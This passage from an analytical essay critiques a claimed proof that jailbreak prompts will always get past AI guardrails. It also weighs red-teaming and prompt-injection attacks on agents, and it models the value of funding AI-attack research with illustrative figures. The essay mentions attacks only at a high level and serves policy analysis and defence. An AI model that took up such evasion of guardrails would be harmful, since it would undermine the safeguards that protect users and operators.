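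The proof appears in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which a security journal published in May 2026. It adapts a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had built on Kurt Gödel's work. Write $K(x)$ for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the prompt $x$. A prompt that repeats "ab" a million times has a small $K(x)$, because a short program can print it. A million random characters have a large one. The argument then has three steps:

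1. Choose a number $n$. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But the guardrails block infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. So $K(x)>n$ for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose a checker, a program that verifies proofs, could confirm that $K(x)>n$ for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms a proof.
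3. That program consists of some fixed instructions, $c$ bits long, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. Its length is therefore about

$$c+\log_2 n$$

If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

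This establishes that a checker can't verify some truths about blocked prompts. Those truths concern the length of computer programs and have nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful, and the guardrails already block the prompts used in the proof. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails therefore doesn't follow.

The conclusion also can't be true of every system, because one that refuses every prompt can't be jailbroken. A complete argument would have to specify how useful the system must remain. The claim is even harder to defend for real models, which Vassilev's second theorem covers, because they accept prompts only up to a certain length. A finite list could therefore contain every harmful prompt in principle, though it would be far too long to write.

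Experience better supports Vassilev's practical advice. Adaptive attacks have beaten one published defence after another, and he cites research in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded nearly every time. He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find.

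Whether constant searching achieves this depends on how many weaknesses there are. If a system has 20 and the red team fixes 10, an attacker has to search about twice as long. If it has 100,000, fixing 10 makes no noticeable difference. Vassilev describes the ways of hiding harmful intent in language as effectively limitless. If that is literally true, finding them one at a time may not help much.

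Red teaming can still help if attackers keep using the same few tricks, as most people who hide instructions in web pages do. It can also do more good if each discovery lets developers block a whole family of prompts.

This is a fair case for a permanent maintenance budget, paid by whoever runs the system, as an airline pays to inspect its aircraft. It is a weaker case for permanent government funding of research into new kinds of attack, which is a different activity from checking a particular product. Even if the need is permanent, it doesn't follow that the funding should grow.

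### What an early warning is worth

A simple model shows what people who disagree about funding would have to settle. Write

$$V=p\times L\times a\times s$$

- $V$ is the value of the research, measured as the loss it prevents on average.
- $p$ is the chance that somebody carries out a serious attack of the kind the research discovers.
- $L$ is the loss the attack would cause.
- $a$ is the chance that defenders act on the warning in time.
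- $s$ is the share of the discovery that is owed to the funding, since other researchers might have made it anyway.

The figures here are invented. With a 5% chance of attack, a $2 billion loss, a 0.3 chance that defenders act and a 0.2 share for the funder,

$$0.05\times \$2\text{ billion}\times 0.3\times 0.2=\$6\text{ million}$$

A programme that costs $10 million would lose money. If defenders were twice as likely to act ($a = 0.6$), the value would be $12 million and the programme would be worth its cost.

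| Input | Starting value | Needed to justify $10 million | Best available evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of attack | 5% | 8.3% | Records of malicious use, which miss secret attacks |
| Loss | $2 billion | $3.3 billion | Almost none |
| Chance that defenders act | 0.3 | 0.5 | Audits, surveys and individual cases |
| Share owed to the funding | 0.2 | 0.33 | Acknowledgements and similar discoveries by other teams |

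Because the formula multiplies its inputs, any one of them would have to rise by two-thirds if the others stayed the same, so none matters more mathematically. In practice, the answer depends on which inputs are most uncertain and which ones somebody can change.

The record of attacks does little to narrow down $p$. Nobody has documented a malicious evasion attack that used gradients in the 13 years since researchers described the method. But even if the chance of a documented case had been 20% every year, 13 years without one would have had about a 5% chance. People already use model extraction and prompt injection, so the dispute over those attacks is about how much harm they do and whether research reduces it.

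The loss is the hardest input to estimate. Matheny spoke of billions in later costs, but C4ISRNET's report gives no calculation. If a 1% chance of losing $100 billion replaces the 5% chance of losing $2 billion, the value rises from $6 million to $60 million. The best case for spending more therefore depends on rare disasters, such as an enemy disabling a whole class of weapons during a war. Past incidents cannot confirm or rule out such an event.

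There is more evidence about whether defenders act, and it is mixed. The survey NSCAI cited is discouraging, although organisations that lack the right tools may not have ignored a warning. Google quickly fixed Gmail's file-type model, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to new cryptography by years. In both cases, the companies owned the systems and had a remedy available.

Congress also sometimes acts on recommendations. According to *AI SECURITY*, more than 19 of the Commission's recommendations went into the defence act for fiscal 2021. That act became law two months before the Commission's final report, so the recommendations must have come from its earlier work. They covered far more than attacks on AI. A recommendation can become law without making any particular system safer, just as the Pentagon can record a technology handover as successful when nobody uses the technology.

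The funder's share is probably small for many famous attacks, because other groups were close to finding them too. For example, if defenders get five years' warning with the funding and would have had four without it, the funder's share is one year out of five, or 0.2. The share would be higher for work like TrojAI's collection of models, which nobody else was likely to pay for.

The model assumes that acting on a warning prevents the whole loss. If the fix works only half the time, the $12 million falls back to $6 million. The model also leaves out the cost of fixes and the help that a published attack can give criminals. It leaves out some benefits too, since research trains people and produces reusable software, and one programme may discover several attacks.

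The model also gives the value of a whole programme, but a decision to increase funding depends on what the extra money adds. Suppose defenders act 60% of the time, so that the first $10 million buys $12 million of protection. If a second $10 million raises the funder's share only from 0.2 to 0.25, it adds only $3 million of protection, so doubling the programme would not be worthwhile even though keeping it is.

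By comparison, improving handovers enough to raise the chance that defenders act from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth $6 million, even if nobody discovers another attack. GAO's proposals for improving DARPA's handovers, which the Pentagon rejected, would presumably cost far less than that for each programme.
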